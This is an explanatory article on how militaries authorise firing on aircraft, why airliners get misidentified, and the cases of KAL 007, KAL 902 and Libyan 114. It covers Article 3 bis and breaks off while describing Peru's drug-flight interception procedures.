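# Human Authorisation of Air-to-Air Engagements and the Risk of Shooting Down Civilian Airliners

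## How the decision to fire on an aircraft is made

In military aviation, an engagement is an attack on one particular aircraft or missile in flight. Software can now fly a fighter, search the sky, track what it finds and propose a target, but armed forces still usually require a person to decide whether to release a weapon, and they settle in advance who that is. The main reason for requiring a person is the risk of misidentification. Civil and military aircraft share airspace, and a bomber and an airliner can look much alike on a radar display. Since 1950, fighters and missile crews have hit more than two dozen airliners, and in most cases a person made the decision to fire.

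Missile crews on the ground or aboard warships made many of the best-documented errors. They go through nearly the same steps as a fighter pilot and the pilot's controllers. The one large difference is that they cannot fly up to the contact and look at it.

### From radar contact to impact

A coastal radar might pick up an echo from an unknown contact 200 kilometres out to sea. The echo gives operators a bearing and a distance, and with some radars a height. Birds, weather and waves also return echoes, so the computer needs several sweeps to combine an object's echoes into a track, which is a record of that object with a number, speed, heading and altitude. A data link then sends the track to other radars, ships and fighters. Even at this stage, two radars may mistakenly report one aircraft as two tracks. The system can also swap the track numbers of two aircraft when their paths cross, so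 that information established about one is attached to the other.

The next step is identification. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), a manual for all American forces, describes this as determining whether an unknown contact is friendly or hostile. The US Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) splits the question into three levels: whether the contact is friend, foe or neutral, what type of aircraft it is, and what its crew intends. A controller may know for certain that a contact is a Boeing 737 of a neutral airline and still not know whether a hijacker is flying it. The identification must be accurate enough to support a decision to engage. The April 2023 edition of the joint manual replaced "attaining" with "achieving" in its definition of identification, according to the US Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*.

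The Joint Chiefs of Staff separate the authority to assign an identity to a track, the authority to commit, and the authority to engage. Committing means preparing to engage, by sending a fighter towards the contact or having a missile battery follow it, but does not include permission to shoot. Even when one unit holds the authority both to commit and to engage, the decision to engage is separate. The US Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) still uses the same three names.

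The pilot then checks that the radar has locked on to the right contact and that the missile can reach it, and presses the release to launch.

Whether anyone can stop the attack after launch depends on the missile. A missile with semi-active guidance homes on energy from the fighter's radar that reflects off the target, so if the pilot breaks the radar lock, the missile will most likely miss. Newer missiles such as the American AIM-120 carry their own radar. The fighter sends corrections early in the flight, but the pilot can no longer influence the missile once its radar has taken over. At an average speed of one kilometre per second, a missile fired from 60 kilometres away takes a minute to arrive, and the pilot can intervene during only part of that time. Some missiles fired from ships or from the ground accept a self-destruct command, which can stop a mistaken attack if someone notices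 the error in time.

### Means of identification and how each one fails

The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish positive identification, which is based on physical evidence such as a coded reply or a visual sighting, from procedural identification, which is based on whether an aircraft follows the rules of the airspace. Both methods can misidentify an aircraft.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a coded radio query to an aircraft. A friendly military aircraft with the right key for the day answers it, and a valid answer is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. The lack of an answer proves very little, because civil airliners do not answer the encrypted military modes, and neither does a friendly fighter whose crew has loaded yesterday's key, switched the set off over enemy territory, or lost an antenna to damage. In a crowded sky, the equipment can also attribute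 one aircraft's reply to another nearby.

A civil transponder replies to radar with a four-digit code assigned by air traffic control and, usually, the aircraft's altitude. Newer transponders also send a permanent address for the airframe. The code is unprotected, so a military crew can enter a civil one, as military transports routinely do. An airliner's crew can enter a wrong digit, the transponder can fail, and a hijacker can switch it off.

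Many airliners also determine their position by satellite navigation and broadcast it about once or twice a second. Anyone with a cheap receiver can follow these broadcasts. They carry no proof of origin, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can forge one, and jamming or false satellite signals can corrupt the position before the aircraft sends it. A missile battery cannot use the broadcasts if it has neither a receiver nor a line to civil controllers.

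Procedural identification relies on flight plans and air routes. Controllers assume that an aircraft is friendly as long as it follows the rules, but may assume that it is hostile if it breaks them and nothing else identifies it. This endangers airliners that stray off course. Korean Air Lines Flight 007 was hundreds of kilometres from its route when a Soviet fighter shot it down in 1983. Late departures and detours around storms also put harmless aircraft where no flight plan shows them, and a hostile pilot can appear friendly by following an airway. The Joint Chiefs of Staff remind commanders that civil aircraft, even those of an adversary, may use an international corridor until the proper authority closes it and publishes a notice.

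Some sensors can help identify an aircraft without its cooperation. Radar echoes from spinning engine blades carry a pattern, which a computer can compare with a library of known engines. This works best from ahead, where the radar beam enters the engine, and less well from the side. It indicates the type of aircraft but not who is on board. The US Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft is derived from the Boeing 737, and several air forces fly tankers with the airframes and engines of airliners. Infrared sensors detect heat, but at long range they show an aircraft only as a bright spot, and cloud blocks them. Passive receivers can recognise the target's own radar if it is switched on.

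Operators usually judge an aircraft's intent by its speed, height and heading, whether it is climbing or descending, and whether its crew answers the radio. All of this is ambiguous. An airliner leaving an airport that it shares with an air force starts out on the same path as a fighter. Radio silence is often harmless too. In October 2026, a British Airways airliner was out of contact for about 30 minutes and the German military sent up two Eurofighters, according to TSN's *Пасажирський літак налякав військових* (2026). Operators may also apply the identity of one track to others that fly in formation with it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this "guilt by association" and note that it raises the risk of both shooting at friendly aircraft and sparing enemy ones.

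The remaining method is a close visual pass, in which a fighter pilot flies alongside the aircraft, looks at its shape, markings and windows, and signals its crew to follow or land. This gives more information about an airliner than any other method, but it requires a fighter within reach and enough time, and it works badly at night or in cloud. The pilot can identify the aircraft this way but learns much less about what its crew intends to do. In 1973, a Libyan Boeing 727 lost its way over Sinai. Israeli pilots flew close to it and signalled it to land, and when it did not, they shot it down, killing 108 of the 113 people aboard.

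The US Air Force normally prefers electronic methods of identifying aircraft, which it considers the fastest and most reliable, and regards visual and procedural methods as less practical but sometimes necessary. That ranking is sensible for telling friendly fighters from enemy ones, but it fits airliners less well, since they carry no military IFF and much of the other electronic evidence about them is unprotected.

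### Combat beyond visual range

Air-to-air missiles can hit targets many tens of kilometres away, but a pilot can recognise another aircraft by eye only within a few kilometres, perhaps somewhat more if it is large and the air is clear. Two aircraft flying towards each other, each at 900 kilometres an hour, close half a kilometre every second and meet two minutes after they are 60 kilometres apart. If the pilot waits until the other aircraft is recognisable at 8 kilometres, they are 16 seconds from meeting, and an enemy with a similar missile could have fired long before.

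Pilots therefore forgo the visual pass against an armed opponent, because it would give the opponent the first shot and might get them killed. They rely instead on electronic and procedural methods, and on whatever a controller reports over the radio or data link. A government can accept the tactical disadvantage and ban firing beyond visual range. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give such a ban as an example of what can be included in rules of engagement, the orders that set out when force may be used and who must approve it. The ban makes most sense where there are many airliners and few enemy fighters. In peacetime, a fighter pilot can usually take the risk of flying close enough to look at an unarmed or silent intruder.

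### Human in, on and out of the loop

A common shorthand sorts weapon systems by what a person can still do about an attack.

A weapon with a human in the loop fires only after a person has approved that particular engagement. Fighter aircraft normally work this way. The aircraft's computer tracks and ranks the targets, but the missile launches only when the pilot presses the release.

A human is "on the loop" when the system can engage by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The nearest public example in air combat is a series of test flights in 2023, in which software flew the X-62A, a modified American F-16, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take over at any moment, and neither side fired live weapons.

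When a human is out of the loop, the system selects and attacks a target and nobody can intervene. The last seconds of an AIM-120's flight nearly meet this description. A person approved the launch against one aircraft, but if the missile's own radar locks on to an airliner that has entered its field of view, no one can correct it.

As that example suggests, the labels describe single steps better than whole weapons. Patriot batteries and warships with the Aegis combat system can identify tracks automatically. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe this as identification with "no man in the loop". They consider it useful when the sky is crowded and time is short, but say it can lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians, or protection for an enemy misidentified as a friend. A person may still have to approve the shot, but will be relying on an identification that no person has checked. Automation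 bias, the tendency to accept such an identification without looking at other evidence, adds to the risk.

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) separates direct control, such as the ability to override the machine, from indirect control, which is the trust that design and testing can justify. It quotes an American delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, which argued that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the system's recommendations exercises little if any judgment. The delegation was defending automation, on the grounds that people can also exercise judgment when they design and test a weapon. But its argument also implies that human approval adds almost no protection for an airliner if the approval takes one second and relies only on the machine's own label.

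### Who holds the authority to fire

The right to order or permit the shot can sit at several levels, and it moves during a conflict.

The pilot is at the bottom of the chain of authority. American unit commanders always keep the right and the obligation to defend their units against an attack or a demonstrated intention to attack, whatever other permissions they lack. In open war, the rules may also let a pilot fire on any contact that meets set criteria. The weapons control status sets how certain air defence units must be of a contact's identity before they fire. Under "free" they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly, under "tight" only at what they have identified as hostile, and under "hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order. An airliner whose transponder has failed is therefore in far more danger under "free" than under "tight", even if the air defence crew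 and radar are the same.

The controllers above the pilot may sit in an airborne radar aircraft, such as the American AWACS, or in a ground control centre that combines data from many radars. According to the US Air Force, either can hold identification, commit and engagement authority if the commander responsible for air defence delegates it. The Air Force also says that where the means of identification are poor, the ground centre may be the lowest tactical level with authority to engage. This makes sense because a pilot with one radar and a narrow view of the sky has less information than the centre, provided that the centre's radar feeds are right.

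In American practice, the joint force commander holds engagement authority and normally delegates it to an air defence commander, who passes it on to regions or sectors. As a conflict goes on, the joint force commander may delegate the authority to commit fighters but keep the authority to engage. This lets fighters get into position without letting a junior headquarters start a wider war by accident.

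Political leaders hold the highest authority to fire, and governments tend to let only them decide whether to shoot at a hijacked airliner with passengers aboard. In the United States, the authority to fire the ground-based interceptors that defend the country against ballistic missiles also comes from the President.

Referring the decision to a higher level of command takes time. The US Air Force favours central control with decentralised execution, and accepts direct control of missions from a distant headquarters only in rare cases where the political stakes demand it. In support, it quotes the analyst Benjamin Lambeth, who wrote of the first six months of the war in Afghanistan that better communications tempted senior leaders to intervene in tactical decisions simply because they could, and that fast-moving ground targets sometimes escaped while approval was pending. With aircraft, the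 same delay would sometimes let an attacker through, and sometimes give the crew of an unresponsive airliner the few minutes they need to find the right frequency. Which of these matters more depends on how many of the contacts are attackers.

### Why most alarms can be false

In an invented example, 1,000 contacts cross a defended area, 5 of them are hostile, and identification is right 99 per cent of the time for both hostile and harmless aircraft. The same arithmetic applies to any figures.

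Suppose that 5 of 1,000 aircraft are hostile and that operators classify both hostile and harmless aircraft correctly 99 per cent of the time. They will flag about 5 hostile aircraft and wrongly flag 1 per cent of the 995 harmless ones, or about 10. About two-thirds of the 15 flagged aircraft are therefore harmless, even though the method is 99 per cent accurate. A crew that takes "99 per cent accurate" to mean that a flagged aircraft is 99 per cent certain to be hostile is making a mistake that psychologists call base-rate neglect.

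In general, if a share *h* of contacts is hostile and identification is right with probability *a* for both kinds, the chance that a flagged contact really is hostile is

*ha* / (*ha* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*)).

Here that is 0.00495 / (0.00495 + 0.00995), or 33 per cent. Other figures give very different results:

| Hostile per 1,000 contacts | Identification right | Hostile aircraft flagged | Harmless aircraft flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
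|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 4.8 | 49.8 | 91% |
| 5 | 99% | 5.0 | 10.0 | 67% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 17% |
| 1 | 99% | 1.0 | 10.0 | 91% |
| 50 | 99% | 49.5 | 9.5 | 16% |
| 500 | 99% | 495.0 | 5.0 | 1% |

Whether an aircraft flagged as hostile really is hostile depends about as much on the number of attackers as on the quality of the equipment. Over a front line without civil traffic, where half of all contacts may be hostile, a flag is nearly always right. The same crew and equipment produce mostly false alarms on a quiet night near a busy airport. The danger is greatest when a crew trained for the front line has to work near the airport, or when a warning of imminent attack leads people to expect many hostile aircraft in a sky still full of airliners.

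A second check helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If a second method, also right 99 per cent of the time, examines the 15 flagged contacts, about 0.1 harmless aircraft and 4.9 hostile ones remain flagged. A contact flagged by both methods therefore has a 98 per cent probability of being hostile. But if both methods rely on the same swapped track number, the second will repeat the first's error and the probability will stay near 33 per cent. A human who approves a shot improves the odds only by adding information, or an interpretation of it, that the first identification lacked.

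How certain should the person be before firing? That depends on the cost of each error. Call the harm of shooting down a harmless aircraft *W*, and the harm of letting a hostile one pass *M*. With a probability *p* that the contact is hostile, firing does less expected harm than holding fire when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, which is the same as

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

If shooting down an airliner and letting an intruder go are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. It rises to 91 per cent if shooting down an airliner is ten times as bad, and to 99 per cent if it is a hundred times as bad. It drops to 9 per cent if letting the intruder go is ten times as bad, as it might be if the intruder could be carrying a nuclear weapon. Firing on the flagged contact in the first example, at 33 per cent, would be justified only if a missed attacker did more than about twice the harm of a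 destroyed airliner.

American doctrine describes a similar trade-off without the mathematics. The Joint Chiefs of Staff let the commander weigh confidence in the identification against the risk of a wrong one. In a mass raid by aircraft and cruise missiles, possibly carrying weapons of mass destruction, the commander may have to accept weaker identification and more friendly fire so that nothing gets through. The formula also leaves out a third choice, which is to wait and look again. While the contact is far from anything it could harm, waiting adds little risk and may bring better evidence. A fighter pilot alongside a silent airliner can usually wait, but a missile crew that believes a cruise missile is 30 seconds away cannot.

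### Airliner shootdowns since 1950

The table counts airline aircraft, passenger and cargo, that military aircraft or surface-to-air missiles hit in flight, including a few that landed safely afterwards.

| Period | Hit by fighters or other military aircraft | Hit by surface-to-air missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 to 1983 | 11 | 3 |
| 1984 to November 2026 | 1 | 13 |

The early cases include El Al Flight 402, which two Bulgarian fighters shot down in 1955 with 58 people aboard. The last early case is Korean Air Lines Flight 007. The fighter column has only one later entry, a Yak-40 that an Azerbaijani attack aircraft damaged in 1992, but the plane landed safely. Most of the recent losses are in the missile column, including Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which was shot down over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people.

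The totals are small and depend on what one counts. They leave out gunfire from the ground, private and government aircraft, and crashes whose cause remains in dispute, such as the loss of an Itavia DC-9 near Ustica in 1980. They also include cases that were not misidentifications. Irregular forces fired in eight of the thirteen missile cases since 1984. Some used shoulder-launched weapons, and some attacked the aircraft deliberately. In 2001 a Ukrainian missile fired in an exercise hit a Siberia Airlines Tu-154 over the Black Sea that nobody had meant to engage, killing all 78 aboard. The missile cases are relevant to combat between aircraft where the fault lay in the track, the identification or the chain of approval. They are less relevant where the fault lay in the missile crew's inability to go and look at the aircraft, unless the fighter is firing beyond visual range, when its pilot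 is in much the same position.

In the most recent disputed case, an Antonov An-28 came down on 27 August 2026 on approach to Minembwe, in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, killing at least four people. A local administrator announced that the Congolese army had shot it down as it was landing with military equipment and food for the M23 rebels, according to Radio Okapi's *Un avion supposé de la coalition l’AFC-M23- RDF abattu par les FARDC* (2026). In allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026), the rebels' spokesman says it was a civilian aircraft carrying humanitarian aid. The two sides agree on roughly where the aircraft was and what happened to it, but not on its purpose.

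## Korean Air Lines Flight 007, 1983

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet Su-15 fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a Boeing 747 flying from New York to Seoul, near the island of Sakhalin on the Soviet Union's Pacific coast. All 269 people aboard died. The fighter had followed the airliner for about 25 minutes. Its pilot, Major Gennadi Osipovich, could see the airliner's lights and fired on orders from officers on the ground.

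The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, investigated the loss in 1983 and again in 1993, when Russia handed over the airliner's flight recorders and recordings of its air defence communications. ICAO found in its *Summary of Findings and Conclusions* that the officers had assumed the aircraft was an RC-135, a four-engined American reconnaissance aircraft. According to a British diplomatic telegram, UKREP ICAO's *Fact Finding Investigation into Shooting Down of Korean Airlines Boeing 747* (1993), ICAO's governing Council released the 1993 report without endorsing it. The recordings are still better evidence than the participants' accounts from years later. Times are in Coordinated Universal Time; clocks on Sakhalin were 12 hours ahead.

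### From unidentified track to military aircraft

Flight 007 refuelled at Anchorage, Alaska, and left at 13:00. Its autopilot could either hold a fixed compass heading or follow the programmed route by inertial navigation, which works out position from the aircraft's own movements. If the crew selected the route when the aircraft was more than 7.5 nautical miles (14 kilometres) from it, the autopilot kept holding the heading. ICAO concluded that the crew had either left the autopilot in heading mode or selected the route when too far from it, and had not noticed. The aircraft was 22 kilometres off its route at Bethel in western Alaska and about 300 kilometres off as it neared the Kamchatka Peninsula. By the end of the flight it was 360 miles (about 580 kilometres) off course, according to *Closing the File on Flight 007* (Sayle, 1993).

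The crew had some hints that they were off course. They could not reach controllers on short-range radio and had to pass position reports through Flight 015, another Korean Air Lines aircraft bound for Seoul. At 18:05 the two crews compared winds, according to the transcripts in ACIG's *The 007-Kill* (2003), a compilation by aviation enthusiasts. Flight 015 had a tailwind of 35 knots and Flight 007 a headwind of 15. Two aircraft a few minutes apart on the same route should have met much the same wind, but neither crew concluded that the aircraft were far apart.

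At about 16:00 the airliner had passed south of an RC-135 circling north-east of Kamchatka, where the Soviet Union planned a missile test that day. An anonymous Soviet rear admiral, quoted on James Oberg's website, recalled that his command centre first assumed the airliner was a refuelling plane, but it then continued south instead of turning back.

Soviet plotters recorded the airliner as track 6065, a single unidentified aircraft. According to ICAO, the air defence command mistook it for an RC-135 because its behaviour and the real RC-135's radio transmissions resembled those of earlier intrusions. When the radars lost contact at 16:37, the plotting team estimated the rest of the track from experience, curving it south as earlier intruders had done. Controllers sent fighters east to meet the airliner, which was still flying south-west. The radars regained contact at 16:46, and the fighters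 turned west to chase it but had to give up at 17:06.

At 17:27 the commanding general in the Sakhalin area received a report that an RC-135 was approaching, though this identification was still provisional. Officers then checked that no Soviet aircraft was in the area, but this could not rule out a foreign airliner. ICAO found that the track's label had changed to "one military aircraft" by 17:45, when Sakhalin's own radars began plotting it, although no Soviet pilot had yet seen the aircraft.

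As far as ICAO could establish, nobody knew both that Flight 007 was an airliner and where it was. Civil controllers in Tokyo, who were in radio contact with the flight, knew it was an airliner but did not know it had strayed off course. Japanese military radar operators saw an aircraft transmitting transponder code 1300 enter Soviet airspace over Sakhalin, but Japan's representatives told ICAO that the operators did not know it was a civil aircraft off its track. American representatives said that military radar stations in Alaska had not noticed the deviation at the time.

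### The order to fire

General Anatoly Kornukov, who commanded the Sokol air base on Sakhalin, argued with his superior, General Valery Kamensky, who wanted to identify the aircraft before any attack. "Maybe it's a civilian craft, or God knows what," Kamensky said, as translated in *Cannonballs and Missile Tests* (The Moscow Times, 2011). Kornukov replied that it had flown over Kamchatka and come from the ocean without identification, which would have been equally true of a lost airliner.

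At 17:53 ground control received an order to treat the contact as a combat target and destroy it if it crossed the border. Five minutes later, according to transcripts published by ICAO, Kornukov told the fighter regiment to bring Osipovich in to identify the target, but to hold him at a distance that allowed an immediate strike. These tasks conflict, because a pilot identifies an aircraft best from close alongside but fires missiles from some way behind. Controllers also had orders not to bring the fighters directly behind the target, because they expected it to have a tail cannon.

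The table combines ICAO's account with the transcripts that ACIG compiled.

| Time | Aboard the airliner | In the Su-15 | On the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:08 | Crew talks with Flight 015 | Osipovich sees the target 4.5 to 5 km away but cannot tell its type in the dark | Kornukov asks how many jet trails it has |
| 18:09 | | | Order to destroy, changed at once to wait for the border |
| 18:10 | | Reports flashing lights on the target | |
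| 18:12 to 18:13 | | Sends an IFF query and gets no reply | |
| 18:15 | Crew asks Tokyo for permission to climb | | Control of the fighters passes to another station |
| 18:17 | | | An officer suggests a passenger aircraft; confusion over whether it has lights |
| 18:18 | | Reports navigation lights and flashing beacon on | |
| 18:19 to 18:21 | Tokyo approves the climb | Flashes his lights and fires his cannon | Orders to make the target land and to fire a warning burst |
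| 18:22 | Aircraft slows as it climbs | Overshoots and comes abeam of it | Order to destroy |
| 18:23 | Crew reports reaching 35,000 feet | Drops back to use missiles | Kornukov complains that the target is escaping |
| 18:26 | A missile explodes | Reports the target destroyed | Kornukov calls for a second fighter, a MiG-23 |

Kornukov did want information from the pilot. When an officer told him there were "apparently" clouds in the way, he answered, in ICAO's transcript, "you must ask the fighter about that." But his next question was how many jet trails the target had, because four would mean an RC-135. A Boeing 747 also has four engines, so the number of trails could not distinguish the two aircraft.

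An observation changes the odds between two explanations only if one makes it more likely than the other does:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the observation if it is a spy plane ÷ chance of it if it is an airliner).

To use invented figures, suppose that the officers put the odds at 9 to 1 in favour of a spy plane. Four jet trails are equally likely from a spy plane or an airliner, so they don't change the odds. Nor does the missing IFF reply, since neither an American military aircraft nor a Korean airliner could answer a Soviet code. But if nearly all airliners show lights at night and only one spy plane in twenty does, seeing lights lowers the odds to about 9 to 20, or a 31 per cent chance of a spy plane. An officer who suspected that the lights were a disguise would lower his estimate less.

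The command considered the aircraft's lights. At 18:17 an officer confirmed the task to destroy the aircraft, remarking that without lights it could not be a passenger aircraft. In ACIG's version of his transmissions, Osipovich had reported flashing lights at 18:10, so either his report had not reached everyone or they had not taken it in. When asked again at 18:18, he confirmed that the lights were on. His answer may have prompted the order to make the intruder land, which followed within about a minute. Some doubt about the aircraft's identity remained, but ICAO found that the command made no exhaustive effort to resolve it.

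Nothing on the cockpit recording suggests that the airliner's crew noticed any warning. Osipovich fired more than 200 cannon rounds, but in a 1991 account that ICAO summarised, he said they were armour-piercing and that he had no tracers, which glow in flight. He did not try to call the airliner, because he would have had to retune his radio and would have lost contact with his ground command. Nobody else on the Soviet side called it on the distress frequency or any other. The airliner's crew spoke to Tokyo at 18:15, 18:20 and 18:22.

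The airliner began to climb at about the time Osipovich fired his warning burst, but the timing was a coincidence. The crew had asked Tokyo for permission to climb, which it granted five minutes later. The airliner lost speed as it climbed, and the fighter overshot it. Soviet officers interpreted the climb as evasion, and ICAO found that this strengthened their belief that the aircraft was an RC-135.

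By then the airliner was about to leave Sakhalin on the far side, and the main concern in the command centres became acting before it crossed the border. "He is already getting out into neutral waters!" Kornukov complained at 18:23. But an aircraft flying out to sea was no longer a threat to anything on the island, and if it was a spy plane, it had already collected whatever it came for. In terms of the firing threshold *W* / (*W* + *M*), the harm *M* of letting it go was small, so the officers needed to be nearly certain before firing. They also did not know exactly where the aircraft was in relation to the border. Their plot showed the aircraft covering 14 nautical miles between 18:25 and 18:26, twice the distance that ICAO calculated from the flight recorder, and ICAO could not determine whether the missile hit the airliner inside Soviet airspace.

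The airliner stayed in the air for at least nine minutes after it was hit. The command sent two other fighters to destroy it with cannon fire, but they did not find it. When the attack was reported up the chain of command, someone asked whether the pilots had said what the target was. According to ICAO's transcript, the reply was that the pilots had seen a four-engined aircraft with its navigation lights on but had not been able to identify it.

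### What Osipovich later said he had seen

Osipovich's accounts contradict each other. In January 1991 he told the Soviet newspaper *Izvestia* that he had fired from about 5 kilometres away and could not identify the type, because Soviet pilots did not study foreign civil aircraft. According to ICAO's summary of the interview, he said he had no idea that it was a passenger aircraft. A few months later he told South Korean television that he had known he was firing at a commercial plane, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knew It Was KAL Jet, Soviet Pilot Tells TV*.

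In 1996 he went further in an interview with the New York Times, which The Spokesman-Review reprinted as *Pilot Defends Shooting Korean Jet*. He said he had flown level with the aircraft, 150 to 200 metres away, had seen two rows of windows and had known it was a civilian type of Boeing. "But for me this meant nothing," he said, because a civilian type is easy to convert to military use. He had told ground controllers about the blinking lights but not that the aircraft was a Boeing, because "they did not ask me."

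The transcripts support Osipovich's account of the lights but do not confirm the close pass. ICAO found that the command centre transcripts suggested he came no closer than 4.5 to 5 kilometres and stayed 8 to 12 kilometres away for most of the interception, though it noted that the plots, the transcripts and his recollections disagreed. Seen from the side, a Boeing 747, about 70 metres long, spans less than one degree of the field of view at 4.5 kilometres and about 20 degrees at 200 metres. Osipovich radioed at 18:22 that he was abeam of the target, so he had some view of its side, in the dark and at an unknown distance, about three minutes before he fired.

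The contemporary evidence fits the *Izvestia* version better, since according to both Osipovich's report at 18:08 and the report after the attack, the pilots could not identify the aircraft. The later version could still be true of the minute or so when he was alongside. In 1996 Osipovich still insisted that the aircraft had been on a spy mission with no passengers aboard, and someone who believes that has little reason to call his shot a mistake.

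### Whether a pilot nearby prevents the error

If the earlier account is right, having a pilot near the target gave the command little information beyond the lights and the jet trails. The later account is stronger evidence against the idea that a human close by protects an airliner, because in that account the pilot recognised the type of aircraft and fired anyway.

Even with a perfect view of the windows, the Soviet pilot could not have known whether anyone aboard was spying. He had never seen a foreign aircraft fly with lights like this one's, and he first thought it was a Soviet transport sent to test the air defences.

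The pilot was no more cautious than the people on the ground, and by his own account he would have fired sooner if he had held the authority to do so. In 1996 he disputed reports that he had urged restraint. He said he had been ready to shoot as soon as the aircraft crossed the border, and he regretted the order to force it to land. In the Roanoke Times (1996) version of the interview, he described the order to take off as "we just have to go up and kill someone".

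The chain of command also limited how much Osipovich's observations could affect the decision. After the attack, officers named General Ivan Tretyak, commander of the Far East Military District, as the person who had authorised it. Kamensky, Kornukov, the fighter regiment's acting commander and the controllers were all between Tretyak and Osipovich. In ICAO's transcript, an officer at a command post said at 18:20 that he could not hear the pilot's radio at all, and another told him which channel to tune to. The questions that reached Osipovich were mostly about distance, lights and whether he had fired.

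The Soviet command had seventeen minutes between Osipovich's first report that he could see the target and the missile launch. It could have used some of that time to send him alongside and ask him to describe the fuselage and windows, while a ground station called the aircraft on the distress frequency. ICAO found that the Soviet aircraft did not follow ICAO standards for intercepting civil aircraft. It is less certain that a full description would have changed the order, since Kornukov believed the flight over Kamchatka had settled the matter.

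### Flight 902 and Flight 114

Korean Air Lines Flight 902 suggests that even a pilot's accurate report may not prevent an attack on an airliner. On 20 April 1978 the Boeing 707, flying from Paris to Seoul by way of Anchorage, strayed into Soviet airspace near Murmansk. American listening posts overheard the interception, according to a book by the journalist Seymour Hersh that James Oberg's website summarises. The Soviet pilots first judged from the size of the radar echo that the aircraft was a Boeing 747, and therefore civilian. One of them then correctly reported the silhouette of a 707, which shares its basic design with the RC-135, and ground control ordered him to attack. When he looked more closely and saw the Korean Air Lines logo, he argued with ground control, but a missile still hit the aircraft. Two of the 109 people aboard died, and the crew landed the damaged aircraft on a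 frozen lake. The account of the argument is third-hand, but if it is accurate, the pilot recognised the aircraft as an airliner and told ground control, which overruled him.

Nobody misidentified the aircraft type when Israeli fighters shot down Libyan Arab Airlines Flight 114, a Boeing 727, over Sinai on 21 February 1973. The crew had got lost in bad weather and believed they were near Cairo. When the airliner turned back west instead of landing, Israeli commanders took this as a refusal and assumed a sinister motive. The chief of staff, General David Elazar, approved the use of force.

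Letting interceptor pilots decide whether to fire might have saved Flight 902, because the pilot ordered to attack it objected, but it would probably not have saved Flight 007. The pilots intercepting Flight 114 would have had to judge the same ambiguous turn as their commanders, with no better evidence of what the airliner's crew intended.

### Article 3 bis

After the loss of Flight 007, ICAO's member states added Article 3 bis to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation. Their assembly adopted the article on 10 May 1984, and it entered into force on 1 October 1998, once 102 states had ratified it.

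The article, as quoted by ICAO, requires states to "refrain from resorting to the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight". If they intercept a civil aircraft, they must not endanger it or the people aboard. The member states "recognize" this duty, and many lawyers take the verb to mean that the duty already existed in customary law. If so, it also binds states that never ratified the amendment.

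A state may still order a civil aircraft to land if the aircraft is flying over the state's territory without permission, or if there are reasonable grounds to think it is being used for purposes contrary to the Convention. The aircraft must obey, but the article does not make disobedience a ground for shooting it down. Under these terms, the Soviet Union could have ordered Flight 007 to land at Sokol but could not have destroyed it for flying on.

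The exception is that Article 3 bis leaves states' rights and obligations under the United Nations Charter unchanged, including the right of self-defence against an armed attack. An airliner that crosses a border by mistake is not carrying out an armed attack, and on the usual reading neither is one that takes photographs. A hijacked airliner flying towards a city is a much harder case.

The article protects only civil aircraft. Officers who believed they were firing on an RC-135 would have thought it did not apply, and its text does not cover the consequences of such a mistake. The interception procedures may therefore matter as much as the ban. According to its 1993 report, ICAO published a manual on intercepting civil aircraft in 1984 and amended its interception rules with effect from November 1986.

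It is disputed whether the article binds states in wartime. Under Article 89 of the Convention, its provisions do not affect the freedom of action of the states concerned in a war, whether belligerent or neutral. In 2022 Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia before the ICAO Council over Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a missile destroyed in 2014 over the fighting in eastern Ukraine. The Council found on 30 June 2025 that Russia had breached its obligations under the Convention, according to the American Society of International Law. If the missile crew mistook the airliner for a Ukrainian military aircraft, as many investigators believe, the finding implies that such a mistake does not excuse the state.

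Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice and argues that Article 89 makes the Convention inapplicable during armed conflict. That argument fits poorly with Russia's denial that its forces took part in the fighting in 2014. Article 89 can also be read more narrowly, as preserving only the freedom that states lawfully have in war. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilian aircraft that are not military objectives, so on this reading Article 89 does not permit shooting at an airliner.

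## Peru's interceptions of suspected drug flights, 1995 to 2001

Between March 1995 and April 2001, Peruvian fighters shot down 15 civil aircraft that American surveillance crews had tracked as suspected drug flights. The last was a floatplane carrying American missionaries. The crews worked under a procedure that the two governments had agreed on to protect innocent people. It included several human checks between the first radar contact and the shot.

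### The joint programme and its required steps

In the early 1990s traffickers flew half-refined cocaine from Peru to Colombia in light aircraft. Peru's air force was willing to destroy them, but its fighters had no radar and could find a target only by sight, so it depended on American tracking. In 1994 the US Justice Department concluded that shooting down a civil aircraft on suspicion of trafficking broke American law, even if a foreign air force did it, and that Americans who supplied the tracking data risked prosecution as accomplices. In its memorandum, reprinted in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on a Review of United States Assistance to Peruvian Counter-Drug Air* (2001), the department also interpreted Article 3 bis as ruling out such attacks except in self-defence.

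Congress then granted immunity on two conditions. There had to be reasonable suspicion that the aircraft was mainly engaged in trafficking, and the President had to determine that trafficking gravely threatened the country's security and that the country had procedures to protect innocent life. President Bill Clinton signed the determination for Peru on 8 December 1994. The programme required these steps, according to the CIA Inspector General's *Procedures Used in Narcotics Airbridge Denial Program in Peru, 1995-2001* (2008):

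1. **Identification.** The Peruvian command post looks for a flight plan that matches the aircraft.
2. **Registration check.** The crew reads the number on the tail, and the command post compares it with a list of registered aircraft. If the flight is legitimate, the interception ends.
3. **Radio calls.** The Peruvians call the aircraft several times, on at least two frequencies.
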